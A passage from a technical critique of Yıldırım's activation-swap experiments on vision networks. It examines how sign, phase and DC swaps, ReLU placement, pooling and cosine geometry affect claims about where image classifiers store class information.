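One could choose the onset, say the first block with a rate above 5%, which is block 2. One could also choose the first block to reach half of the final rate, which is block 5, or the start of the plateau, say the first block within two percentage points of the final rate, which is block 9. Each rule is reasonable, but the resulting blocks span most of the network.

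Onset is the most sensitive of the three to how it is defined. With nearly 5,000 mixed states, the standard error at a rate of 1% is about 0.14 percentage points, so even the 2% at block 1 is clearly above chance. Defining onset by statistical significance would therefore place it at block 1, even though 98% of mixed states there do not follow the sign donor.

The curve is also an average over pairs, so the 48% at block 5 means that about half the outputs match the sign donor's class. Each output either matches that class or doesn't, so a smooth rise could consist entirely of abrupt switches at different blocks for different photographs. To check this, one would record, for each mixed state, the earliest block at which the output follows B and continues to do so at every later block, and report the spread of these blocks.

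The choice of rule affects the comparison between Yıldırım's networks. "ViT commits in its first block" describes onset, while "about 76% by layer 2" describes the plateau of PRISM2D. ViT comes first by onset, but PRISM2D may come first by plateau, since it is within four points of its final rate after two of its ten blocks, while ViT keeps climbing towards 91%. ResNet-50 is late under all three rules because its sign curve stays near chance until the last few blocks.

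Depth is also only roughly comparable across networks. Yıldırım plots the curves against the fraction of blocks completed, but a block in ViT lets every patch exchange information with every other, while a block in ResNet-50 combines only nearby locations.

### The same exchange on raw pixels

Yıldırım also swapped the Fourier phases of the photographs themselves, repeating the 1981 experiment with a network in place of a human viewer. The output of PRISM2D and GFNet followed the phase donor in only about 14% of cases. Swaps inside the networks reached roughly five times that rate, so Yıldırım concludes that the networks build the phase code rather than inherit it from the pixels.

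The 14% from the pixel swap is a fair comparison only for the GFNet curve, which reaches 72%, because both swaps exchange spatial Fourier phases, although the pixel swap uses a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and the GFNet swap uses 14 by 14 tokens. The PRISM2D swap exchanges each activation's own angle instead, so the experiment has no pixel counterpart for its 76%.

The sign swaps don't have one either, although it would be easy to make. The networks receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so a negative number means "darker than average". Swapping these signs would give a picture that keeps B's pattern of light and dark areas, and networks might recognise it more than 14% of the time.

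The pixel baseline also varies enormously between networks. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, recombined the magnitudes and phases of all possible pairs in a set of test photographs and recorded the same three rates:

| Network | Follows phase donor | Follows magnitude donor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
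| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

If the ViT in Yıldırım's study has a similar baseline, the rise from pixels to the last block is less than threefold, not fivefold. Its baseline may be slightly different, because the ViT that Kim and colleagues (2022) tested had trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet. The larger collection may also explain part of that ViT's lead over ResNet-50.

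These results also show why any report of a swap should include the "other" rate. Among outputs that followed either donor, 95% followed the phase donor in ResNet-50 and 99% did in ViT-B. These shares alone would suggest that the two networks behave almost identically, but one of them followed neither donor in nearly all of the pictures.

Pixel phases may carry information about the class even if the rate on pixels is low. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) trained a ResNet-50 only on recombined pictures made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When each picture had the label of its phase donor, the network correctly classified 92.7% of ordinary images, compared with 94.1% after ordinary training. When each had the label of its magnitude donor, the network classified 51.7% correctly, far above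 the 10% expected by chance.

So both components of the pixels carry class information, and the phases carry most of it. A network trained only on ordinary photographs fails on recombined ones partly because the noise spread over the whole picture makes them look so strange. The increase from 14% to 72% in GFNet shows that the network turns the information into a form that survives the swap. It isn't evidence that the pixels' phases lacked the information.

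The same caution applies to the early part of every depth curve. At layers where the output does not yet follow B, the component may lack the class, or it may contain it in a form that later layers cannot use when the magnitudes come from another image.

### Do the curves explain texture and shape?

Yıldırım proposes that the curves explain the well-known tendency of convolutional networks to rely more on texture and attention-based networks such as ViT to rely more on shape. The proposed reason is that the two kinds of network differ in how early and how readily they express the class in phases or signs. This assumes that the difference in texture and shape reliance exists, that phase corresponds to shape and magnitude to texture, and that the architecture causes the difference in the curves.

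The idea of a texture bias became popular in 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test of whether shape or texture decides how an image is classified. They used a style-transfer program to give a picture of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks mostly named the texture. The test's score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

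Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, argued that the texture bias arises because convolutional networks rely too much on the magnitudes of an image's Fourier transform unless their training prevents it. They based this on training runs on CIFAR-10 and on examples such as an image that combined the phases of a revolver with the magnitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. A convolutional network classified that image as a jigsaw puzzle, although people could still see the revolver.

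The revolver appears to be an unusual case. In the much larger sample that Kim, Kim and Lee tested, ResNet-50 followed the magnitude donor in about one picture in 900, less often than it followed the phase donor. After phases and magnitudes are swapped, the network usually names neither object, which would be unexpected if it relied strongly on magnitude.

#### Phase is not the same as shape

Yıldırım accepts that the link between phase and shape is only a loose analogy for signs, but considers it clean for spatial Fourier phases and the DC term. Yet the contrast between an early ViT and a late ResNet-50 comes from the sign curves. With spatial phases, ResNet-50 follows the phase donor most strongly in its early blocks. So if phase means shape, the supposedly texture-biased network uses shape early on, at least by the measure that best fits this idea.

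Even in ordinary pictures, phase can carry texture as well as shape. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained small networks to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. In one version, they gave the lace patches the magnitudes of the cotton patches, so only the phases could distinguish the two classes. The networks still learned the task, and since both classes are textures, the phases must have carried texture.

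They also tested networks during training on patches with exchanged phases. Early in training, the exchange made little difference because the networks relied on magnitudes. Later, it reduced their performance because they had begun to use phases as well. How much a network depends on phase can therefore change during training, even though its architecture stays the same.

#### The texture bias is itself in doubt

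Several recent studies question the difference the curves are supposed to explain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that, in pictures with conflicting cues, the new texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture more room than shape. The transferred textures also bring in colours and pieces of outline.

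They weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

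| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |

The basic ResNet-50 depends most on the shapes of parts, and a better training recipe brings the same architecture close to ViT. However, by the measures that Burgert and colleagues used, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the first column may understate how much networks rely on texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. These problems make the exact role of texture uncertain, but they do not explain why the two ResNet-50s differ more from each other than the better-trained one differs from ViT.

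Kim, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the test with cues that people could recognise more reliably. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the 2019 pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. The drop is partly by design, because they chose the new pictures to make shape and texture about equally recognisable. Still, a preference that disappears when the cues are balanced is a poor basis for a theory about architectures. In the same study, two transformers with added local processing were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT, although attention across the whole image is supposed to favour shape.

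*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* also supports this, though less strongly. This 2026 study removed the texture from pictures but kept some of their edges, and tested the prediction that a ViT would use the remaining edges better than a convolutional network. The ViT did worse, retaining 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy. But it was a very small network trained on CIFAR-10, and larger ones might behave differently.

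#### Unequal networks

Yıldırım's comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training either. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and ViT-B/16 about 86 million, while PRISM2D and GFNet have 7 million each. The two larger networks were also trained on ten times as many classes. Yıldırım notes that these differences affect comparisons between networks but not the trend with depth within each network.

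These differences undermine the kind of comparison that the texture proposal needs. A better test would apply the same sign swap to the two versions of ResNet-50 in the table above. If an early sign code produces reliance on shape, the better-trained version's curve should rise earlier. If both curves stay near chance until the last few blocks, the late rise must have some other cause, such as the ReLU or the pooling of activations before the final layer.

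## How rectification, pooling and the class token shape the result

Where a swap is made can hide its effect or guarantee it. Both happen in ResNet-50, because every block ends in a ReLU and the last block feeds directly into global average pooling. ViT-B/16 has a related problem, since its final layer uses only a single token.

### The same swap on either side of a ReLU

Yıldırım first swapped signs after the final ReLU of each ResNet-50 block, and the output hardly ever followed the sign donor at any depth. With the swap just before that ReLU, the output followed the sign donor up to 88% of the time in the last blocks.

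Suppose four units pass through a ReLU, after which the network adds the first two to get a "dog" score and the last two to get a "car" score:

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Dog score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (3, 1, −2, −4) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Image B | (−1, 2, 5, 1) | (0, 2, 5, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| B's signs, swapped before the ReLU | (−3, 1, 2, 4) | (0, 1, 2, 4) | 1 | 6 |
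| B's signs, swapped after the ReLU | – | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |

After the ReLU, B has no minus signs left to give, so the mixed state is simply A's own state. (Many programming libraries give zero a sign of zero instead of plus. The swap then also deletes A's activations wherever B has a zero, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). It still can't turn on a unit that was off in A, and the output is still "dog".)

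Before the ReLU, the swap determines which units stay on. If a and b are the two images' values at one position, the ReLU passes on

ReLU(|a| · sign(b)) = |a| if b > 0, and 0 otherwise

The later layers therefore receive A's activation sizes in B's pattern of active units. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) found such patterns to be highly class-specific in the deeper layers of simpler ReLU networks. Later layers still receive the sign code after the ReLU, as the difference between zero and a positive number. Yıldırım describes the code as hidden by the ReLU, but this is true only for the sign swap.

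In the third row, the 2 and the 4 in the mixed state come from A's −2 and −4, which the ReLU would normally have set to zero. The −4 was A's strongest evidence against "car", but with its sign flipped it becomes the strongest evidence for it. The swap therefore biases the comparison between B's signs and A's sizes towards B, because A loses some of its own active units and its suppressed units now count towards B.

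The size of this effect depends on how many values the ReLU removes. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) measured this in a lightly pruned ResNet-18 trained on small images, where the share of zeros after a ReLU rose from 29% in the first of four stages to 66% in the last. If the signs of two images were independent, 66% of the sizes in a late mixed state would come from values that the ReLU removes in A's own run. The share in ResNet-50 is probably lower, because two photographs are likely to share some active units and because *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), which found the same trend with depth in ResNet-50, found fewer zeros at the end of a block than inside it.

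The growing number of zeros does not explain why the swap works only in late blocks. If a share p of the values is positive, two independent images differ in sign at a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the positions. This fraction is 41% in the first stage and 45% in the last, so the swap changes almost as many signs in early blocks as in late ones.

#### Signs as a count of active locations

In the last block, only the ReLU and the pooling stand between the sign swap and the final layer. Each feature map has 49 locations at this point. After the swap, the mean of a channel is

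μ = (n_B / 49) · m

where n_B is the number of locations at which B's value is positive, and m is the average size of A's values at those locations. Suppose a channel that responds to fur is positive at 30 locations for a dog and at 5 for a car, and the dog's values have an average size of 2 everywhere. The dog's signs would give a mean of at least 1.2 with these sizes, and the car's signs give 0.2. The swap has removed most of the fur signal without changing a single size.

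B's signs may therefore determine the class here mainly because they determine how much of the picture each channel responds to. Shuffling B's signs among the locations within each channel would test this, since it keeps the number of positive signs in each channel the same. If the follow rate stays near 88%, the positions of the signs don't matter, and the "sign code" at this depth is largely another way of setting the channel means.

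### Why the DC swap has to reach 93%

Yıldırım also swapped the DC terms, and with them the channel means. Immediately before pooling, the output followed B in 93% of cases. The mean of the mixed state is

μ(h_A − μ(h_A) + μ(h_B)) = μ(h_A) − μ(h_A) + μ(h_B) = μ(h_B)

The final layer receives only these means, so it computes the same scores as it would for B, apart from rounding. The output therefore matches B's label if and only if the network classifies B correctly, which it does for about 93% of photographs.

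The architecture guarantees this result, so it doesn't satisfy the third premise of the argument from swapping. The same swap would reproduce B's scores even in a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned to store the class in its channel means. It shows only that the final layer uses those means, which we already know from the design.

The DC swap is still worth running as a check on the code. A rate of 80% would point to a bug, such as a wrong site, mismatched pairs or a Fourier transform with the wrong scaling. The complementary swap is a second check. It takes every frequency except DC from B, so the means and the output must remain A's, as Yıldırım also found.

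Swapping spatial Fourier phases must also fail at this site. After a ReLU, the mean of a feature map can't be negative, so the DC term has a phase of zero in both images. Swapping the phases therefore leaves A's means unchanged, and the output stays with A. (A map that is zero everywhere has no defined phase, so the code needs a rule for that case.) A phase curve extended to this site must end near zero, whatever the network has learned.

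The long flat stretch of the DC curve is the informative part because convolutions and ReLUs still lie between the swap and the pooling at these earlier blocks, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that the swap will succeed or fail. The DC swap has no effect until the last few blocks, so B's channel means can't override the layout of A's feature maps for most of the network's depth.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, found a similar boundary in a training experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise seven kinds of object in three styles of picture and tested it on a fourth style, such as sketches. During training, they blended the mean and standard deviation of each channel with those of another image, without changing the label. Blending should help if these statistics describe style and hurt if they determine the class.

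| Blending after | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| No stage | 79.5% |
| Stage 1 | 80.1% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 81.6% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 82.8% |
| Stages 1 to 4 | 75.6% |

The statistics also formed clusters by style in the first three stages and by class in the fourth, which places the change somewhere in the fourth stage, the last three blocks of ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that pooling passes on only the means, so the means just before it must contain the class information. The accuracies alone would be weaker evidence, because a network that trains on blended means may learn to ignore them. The clusters make it less likely that this explains the whole pattern.

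### Does the class move from layout into averages?

The table combines the results for ResNet-50.

| Taken from B | Early blocks | Last blocks | Immediately before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, after the ReLU | near chance | near chance | must fail |
| Signs, before the ReLU | near chance | up to 88% | – |
| Spatial Fourier phases | about 70% near block 2 | much lower | must fail |
| DC terms | no effect | rising | 93%, as it must |

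From these curves Yıldırım concludes that spatial structure carries the class at first, and that the channel means computed by pooling carry it later. A shift in that direction is plausible, but the three curves support it less strongly than their number suggests. Between blocks, every feature map is non-negative, so a phase swap always leaves A's means in place. Once the later layers rely on the means, the phase swap must lose some of its effect and the DC swap must gain some. The falling phase curve and the rising DC curve therefore partly measure the same change. If the signs in the last block work by setting the means, the third curve is not independent of the other two either.

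After block 2, each activation in ResNet-50 depends on a patch of at most 35 by 35 pixels in the 224 by 224 photograph. Most objects are larger than that, so the network has probably not identified them yet. As in ViT's first block, the high follow rate reflects what the remaining blocks can recover from B. The information from which the network computes the class changes form as it moves through the blocks.

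Rectifying values before averaging them can produce such a change. A row of stripes with the values (1, −1, 1, −1) has a mean of zero, even if the stripes shift by one position. After a ReLU, the row becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), or (0, 1, 0, 1) if shifted, and the mean is 0.5 either way. The mean now measures how strong the stripes are, regardless of where they lie. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2022), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, argue that image classifiers depend on repeating this step. They built a network with fixed wave-like filters, learned combinations of channels, and a non-linear step that discards the phase of each filter's output. With skip connections, which let some phases through, its error rate on ImageNet was 30.1%, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18. Accuracy was considerably lower with non-linear steps that shrink the size of the filter outputs but keep their phases.

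This is compatible with the finding that the output follows phase. Early layers need phase because it records how the parts of the picture fit together, but later layers can discard it once those arrangements have been turned into channel values. Every ReLU contributes to this conversion, so the change may be more gradual than the late rise of the DC curve suggests. Top-class scoring would not reveal the change until B's means outweigh everything that remains of A.

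Some information about the class also seems to remain in the spatial layout. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the locations within each feature map in the last 30% of layers of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Rearranging a map doesn't change its mean, so if the late layers used only the means, accuracy should have stayed at 74.1%, but it fell to 23.5%. Because they rearranged each map separately, they also separated features that had occurred at the same location, which may explain part of the drop.

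With the same shuffling applied during training, the network reached 74.07% accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained and tested with shuffling in the last 6% of its layers lost less than one percentage point. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to classify images without spatial layout in their late layers, but the normally trained VGG-16 still used it. In such a network, class information moves entirely into averages only at the pooling layer, because that layer outputs nothing else.

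Channel averages can retain information about position. A channel that responds only to objects on the left will have a high mean when an object is there. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks can recover locations from the pooled values in this way. The same information can therefore appear in either the spatial structure or the channel averages.

The block 0 point on the ResNet-50 curves provides little evidence about these effects. There, 48% of outputs match neither donor, compared with an error rate of about 7% on unaltered photographs. Yıldırım attributes this to a mixed state outside the range of natural activations.

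### Why ViT's patch-token curve dips

In ViT-B/16, the curve for spatial Fourier phases dips in the late blocks. Swapping these phases changes only the patch tokens, and the final layer uses only the class token.

Changing the patch tokens after the last block cannot affect the output. If they are changed just before that block, they have only one attention step in which to influence the class token, which still carries whatever it collected from image A in earlier blocks. Yıldırım therefore attributes the dip to the readout, because the class token has already gathered the class information by the late blocks and B's phases arrive too late. The dip is not evidence that the patch tokens have stopped storing information in their phases.

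It is less certain how early the class token gathers information about the class. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed the class token from the first 11 layers of a transformer, so that the patches could exchange information only with each other, and concluded that the token takes in global information mostly at the last layer. If the same were true of ViT-B/16, swapping the patches just before the last block should still work well. But the experiment shows that one layer can be enough when the token has no information from earlier layers. In Yıldırım's swap, the token already holds information about A, which may outweigh B's patches.

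Other work suggests that class information builds up more gradually. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear probes on CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger transformer, and found that the class token held less class information than the average normal patch token in the middle layers but more in the final layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that many layers contributed to the class token's activations, while patch tokens' activations came mainly from their own layer.

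Patch tokens can still affect the output halfway through the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used a transformer trained to count objects. Replacing one object's token in a middle layer with the corresponding token from a picture of two objects changed the answer from 1 to 2.

To show how much of the dip is due to the readout, one could replace all the patch tokens at each block with B's, both sizes and signs, and keep only A's class token. This must reproduce B's output at the entrance to the first block, where the class token is still the same for every image, and A's output after the last block. Between those points, the curve estimates the largest effect that swapping patch tokens could have at each depth. If the phase curve falls no faster than this one, the readout explains the whole dip.

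The sign swap covers all 197 tokens, but the tokens responsible for its effect change with depth, so the smooth rise to 91% combines measurements of two different things. At the entrance to the first block, the whole effect comes from the patch tokens, because the class tokens are identical and swapping their signs does nothing. After the last block, the whole effect comes from the class token's 768 numbers, about 0.5% of the activations in the swap.

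### Choosing a site

Many of these outcomes are predictable without running the network. Before interpreting a swap, a researcher can work through the following steps:

1. Follow the activations from the site to the output and note what each operation removes. Check also for residual connections that carry information past the site.
2. Work out which of the remaining quantities come from B. If none do, the swap must fail. If all do, it must match clean accuracy. Only if both images contribute does the result depend on what the network has learned.
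3. Run the swaps with guaranteed outcomes first, and repeat them on an untrained copy of the network. In both networks the scores themselves, not just the top class, should equal those of the predicted donor.
4. If a swap must fail at one site, try the nearest site where the component can still vary, as with the move to just before the ReLU.

Small details of the architecture can change the prediction. A DC swap after GFNet's last block is not guaranteed to produce B's scores, even though GFNet also averages over its grid before the final layer. GFNet normalises each token before averaging, which rescales different locations by different amounts, so A's layout also affects the averages.

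## Is the mixed state just the donor's state?

If the sizes of the activations at some layer were nearly the same for every photograph, combining A's sizes with B's signs would reproduce B's activations almost exactly. The network would then output B's class, but this would be no more informative than a complete swap.

To check this, Yıldırım measured how close the mixed state is to B's own activations, using the cosine between them. The cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Direction matters because, for activations of a given length, each class's score in the final linear layer depends on how well their direction matches that class's weights.

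### Closeness to B follows from the sizes

Each entry of the mixed state is |h_A| · sign(h_B). A number multiplied by its own sign gives its size, so multiplying this entry by h_B gives |h_A| · |h_B|. Summed over all positions i, this becomes

h̃ · h_B = Σ |h_A,i| · |h_B,i|

The swap doesn't change any sizes, so the mixed state is exactly as long as h_A. Dividing by the two lengths gives the identity that Yıldırım derives:

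cos(h̃, h_B) = cos(|h_A|, |h_B|)

The mixed state is therefore as close to B as A's sizes are to B's sizes. The identity also holds for complex channel phases, and for spatial Fourier phases if the sizes are the Fourier coefficients' sizes.

In the toy layer, A is (3, 1, −2, 1), B is (1, −2, 4, 1), and the mixed state with B's signs is (3, −1, 2, 1). The mixed state's cosine is 14/(√15 · √22), or 0.77, with B and 0.33 with A. The cosine between A and B is −0.33.

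In the trained networks, Yıldırım found cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 between the mixed state and the state of the phase or sign donor. Whether this is surprisingly close depends on the cosines the swap would give without any learning.

### What random vectors give

Suppose that every entry of h_A and h_B is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. These vectors don't represent any picture or class. With many entries, the cosine between the mixed state and B approaches

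(average size)² / (average squared size)

For a Gaussian with a variance of 1, the average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the cosine is 2/π, or about 0.64. For complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both Gaussian, the cosine is π/4, or about 0.79. The cosine with the magnitude donor is about 0 in both cases. With real numbers, B's signs match A's in half of the positions, so the positive and negative products cancel.

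| Cosine of the mixed state with | Sign swap, real entries | Phase swap, complex entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or phase donor | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Magnitude donor | 0 | 0 |
| An unrelated vector | 0 | 0 |

Spatial Fourier phases behave like the complex case because all but 4 of the 196 coefficients of a 14 by 14 feature map are complex. The reported cosine range of 0.7 to 0.8 includes the value for random complex vectors and starts slightly above the value for random real ones. A cosine of this size is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to store anything in its phases or signs.

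Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, made a closely related calculation to explain why networks can work with weights and activations that are only +1 or −1. They showed that the cosine between a random vector with many entries and the vector of its signs is close to √(2/π), an angle of about 37 degrees. Two unrelated random vectors with 768 entries are almost always within about 6 degrees of a right angle, so by comparison a vector's signs preserve most of its direction.

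After the sign swap, B's activations and the mixed state have the same signs, and each has a cosine of 0.80 with the vector of those signs. Their remaining parts are unrelated, so the cosine between them is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64.

Signs and sizes differ in this way because sizes are never negative. Swapping one set of sizes for another therefore leaves a positive average, while swapping signs leaves an average of zero. Fourier transforms have a similar asymmetry. *Statistical Interpretation of the Importance of Phase Information* (2007) proves that the inverse transform of random magnitudes converges to a positive value at one position and to zero everywhere else. Filtering a picture with such a spike leaves it almost unchanged, but there is no such result for random phases.

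### A classifier with no special sign code

A simple classifier shows how this geometry affects a follow rate. Each of its 100 classes has a prototype, a vector of 768 random Gaussian numbers. Every image produces exactly its class's prototype, and the classifier outputs the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity with the activations.

Combining A's sizes with B's signs gives a state whose cosine with B's prototype is about 0.64. Its cosine is 0 ± 0.06 with A's prototype and 0 ± 0.04 with each of the others. The output follows the sign donor almost every time, although nobody trained this classifier or designed it to use signs.

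The sizes in this example identify the image as well as the signs do. Each prototype has its own pattern of sizes, so a program that compared only sizes would name A's class every time. The follow rate is close to 100% because the readout compares directions, which depend more on signs than on sizes. The rate therefore doesn't show that the class is stored in the signs rather than the sizes.

This can work even when images match their prototypes only loosely. Suppose only a tenth of the variance in an image's activations comes from the prototype and the rest is noise. The cosine with the right prototype is then 0.32 for an unaltered image and 0.20 for a mixed state. The output would still follow the sign donor more than 99% of the time.

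This matters most for the follow rates at the last block, such as the 91% in ViT-B/16. Any accurate classifier must arrange its last activations so that a linear layer can separate the classes. If the class information is spread over many units with varied signs, this geometry will usually make the prediction follow B after a sign swap.

The outcome would be different if the network used a single unit for each class. With 100 units, for example, the dog unit might be large and positive for dogs while the others are close to zero with random signs. In a mixed state with a dog's sizes and a car's signs, the dog unit would still be by far the largest. The output would be "dog" if the car photo gave that unit a positive sign, and an arbitrary class otherwise. The 91% in ViT therefore shows that the network's class information does not depend on a few dominant units.

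#### Trained networks and the prototype picture

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, tested something similar to the prototype classifier on trained networks. They took only the signs of the last hidden layer, found the 15 training images whose signs best matched those of a test image, and chose the most common class among them. In networks that were wide and deep enough, this method came within three percentage points of the network's own accuracy. The result held for 540 networks of three types, trained on small images. In narrow or shallow networks, the signs alone did considerably worse.

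They explain this by splitting each unit's contribution to a class score into two parts. The first part depends only on the unit's sign, because it assumes the unit has its typical size for that sign. The second is the deviation from that typical size. If the signs favour the right class on average, the sum of the first parts grows in proportion to the number of units d. The deviations partly cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √d, and wide layers therefore rely mostly on signs.

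The signs must also favour the right class, and this condition largely failed in networks with only one hidden layer, even with 4,096 units. Exact sizes matter little in a wide layer because of the geometry, but the network still has to learn signs that separate the classes.

The trained networks also did not need tight clusters like those in the prototype example. In fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the activations usually varied more within classes than between them. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activations was at most about 70% accurate, compared with about 80% for the networks. The signs were still enough to identify the class.

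#### What the geometry does not explain

The calculation is little help in predicting the depth at which the output should start to follow B, the sign donor. Sizes are non-negative at every depth, so the mixed state should be fairly close to B's state in early layers as well as late ones. Yet the sign curve for ResNet-50 stays near chance until the last few blocks, even with the swap before the ReLU, while the curve for ViT-B/16 rises from the start. Closeness to B alone cannot explain this difference.

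The swap on raw pixels also suggests that a mixed state can be close to B in direction and still be unrecognisable to later layers. Broad waves dominate most photographs, so two photographs have similar Fourier magnitudes, and by the identity above, the mixed picture should be close to its phase donor. But GFNet predicted that donor's class in only about 14% of cases.

The depth at which following begins and the differences between sites are therefore more informative than the curve's final height. They show when the remaining layers can use B's signs despite A's sizes, but not that the network had to learn a sign code for this. *Keep the phase! Signal recovery in phase-only compressive sensing* (2020) proves that the phases of random complex measurements can be enough to recover a signal's exact direction, provided the signal is sparse (has few non-zero components) and there is no noise.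 Recovery from phases alone took roughly twice as many measurements as recovery from phases and magnitudes together. Even the phases of an untrained layer can therefore preserve most of what was in its input.

### What changes when two images share signs

Activations in real networks are not independent from one photograph to another. Some units are usually positive and others usually negative, so A and B agree in more than half of their signs. To include this, we can give every unit a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and a part that differs between images. If both parts are Gaussian across units and c is the cosine between h_A and h_B, the mixed state's cosines are

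with the sign donor: (2/π) · (√(1 − c²) + c · arcsin c)

with the magnitude donor: (2/π) · (arcsin c + c · √(1 − c²))

| Cosine between A and B | Signs that agree | Cosine with sign donor | Cosine with magnitude donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The mixed state gets closer to both donors as their overlap grows, but it approaches the magnitude donor, A, faster. The two cosines are equal when c is about 0.67 and the signs agree in about 74% of positions. Beyond that point, the mixed state is closer to A. The same threshold applies to a linear readout that uses only the part of the state that differs between images.

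So even in this simple model, the output need not follow the sign donor. In the extreme case, after a ReLU, the state stays A's. A sign curve could also rise with depth because images come to share fewer signs, even if the network stored the class the same way at every layer. To rule this out, a study should report the share of signs that agree at each layer.

The random-vector calculation is probably least reliable in early layers. Anderson and Berg trained a network on small photographs and found that replacing its weights with their signs preserved the weighted sums well in every layer except the first. The input to that layer was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Three directions accounted for 90% of the variation between patches, and the two largest were uniform changes of colour across the patch. Such data doesn't point in random directions relative to the units,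 so the formula for random vectors doesn't apply.

### Yıldırım's replies

Yıldırım anticipates the objection that the mixed state is essentially B's state, and gives three replies.

Sizes still differ between images. Yıldırım measured the correlation between A's and B's sizes, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average. The correlation rises with depth but stays near 0.6. It would be 1 if all photographs produced the same sizes.

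This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the sizes are the same for every image, but it doesn't show that the sizes contain information about the picture. Sizes that record nothing about the picture could produce similar results if some units were typically large and others small, and each size otherwise varied at random. In a network with complex activations, the correlation between two images would then be 0.6 if the standard deviation of the units' typical sizes were about 83% of their mean. The cosine would still be π/4, or 0.79, which is in the reported range.

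Another reply is that the activations of unrelated inputs often have a high cosine anyway, a property called anisotropy. Yıldırım extends this point from language models to ViT-B/16, citing Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot's *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024). Their measurements give this extension little support. Several vision transformers had high cosines, but ViT was among the exceptions, with a low average cosine at every layer. Most convolutional networks also had low cosines. The exception was ResNet-50, whose activations became less alike with depth.

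Yıldırım does not rely on those measurements alone, and compares the mixed state's cosine with the cosine between A and B at the same layer. On this reading, the 0.7 to 0.8 is a gap above a baseline and not closeness to B. However, a gap above the baseline means that the mixed state is closer to B than A was, which is what the objection claims. Simple algebra also guarantees that the gap can never be negative:

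cos(|h_A|, |h_B|) ≥ cos(h_A, h_B)

The products on the left are all positive or zero, while those on the right can cancel, so the comparison would have come out this way in any network. A more useful comparison would be with the cosine between two photographs of the same class. If two photographs of dogs typically have a cosine of 0.5 at some layer, a mixed state with a cosine of 0.75 to its sign donor is closer to that donor than one dog photograph typically is to another, and it would not be surprising if the network put the mixed state and the donor in the same class.

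Yıldırım mainly replies that the evidence is predictions rather than distances. A small shift among similar activations would not by itself change the output, but the output does change to B's class. This is a good answer to the worry that the states are all too similar for the distances to mean anything. It does not answer the prototype example, in which the geometry also causes the predictions to change to B's class.

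### The third-image control

Yıldırım also tested whether the output still follows the phase or sign donor when that donor changes. This control keeps A's sizes but replaces B's phases or signs with those of a third image, C, whose class differs from both A's and B's.

| | B as donor: output is B | C as donor: output is C | C as donor: output is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D, layer 2 | 72.2% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
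| PRISM2D, layer 9 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 2.7% |
| GFNet, layer 11 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 12.0% |

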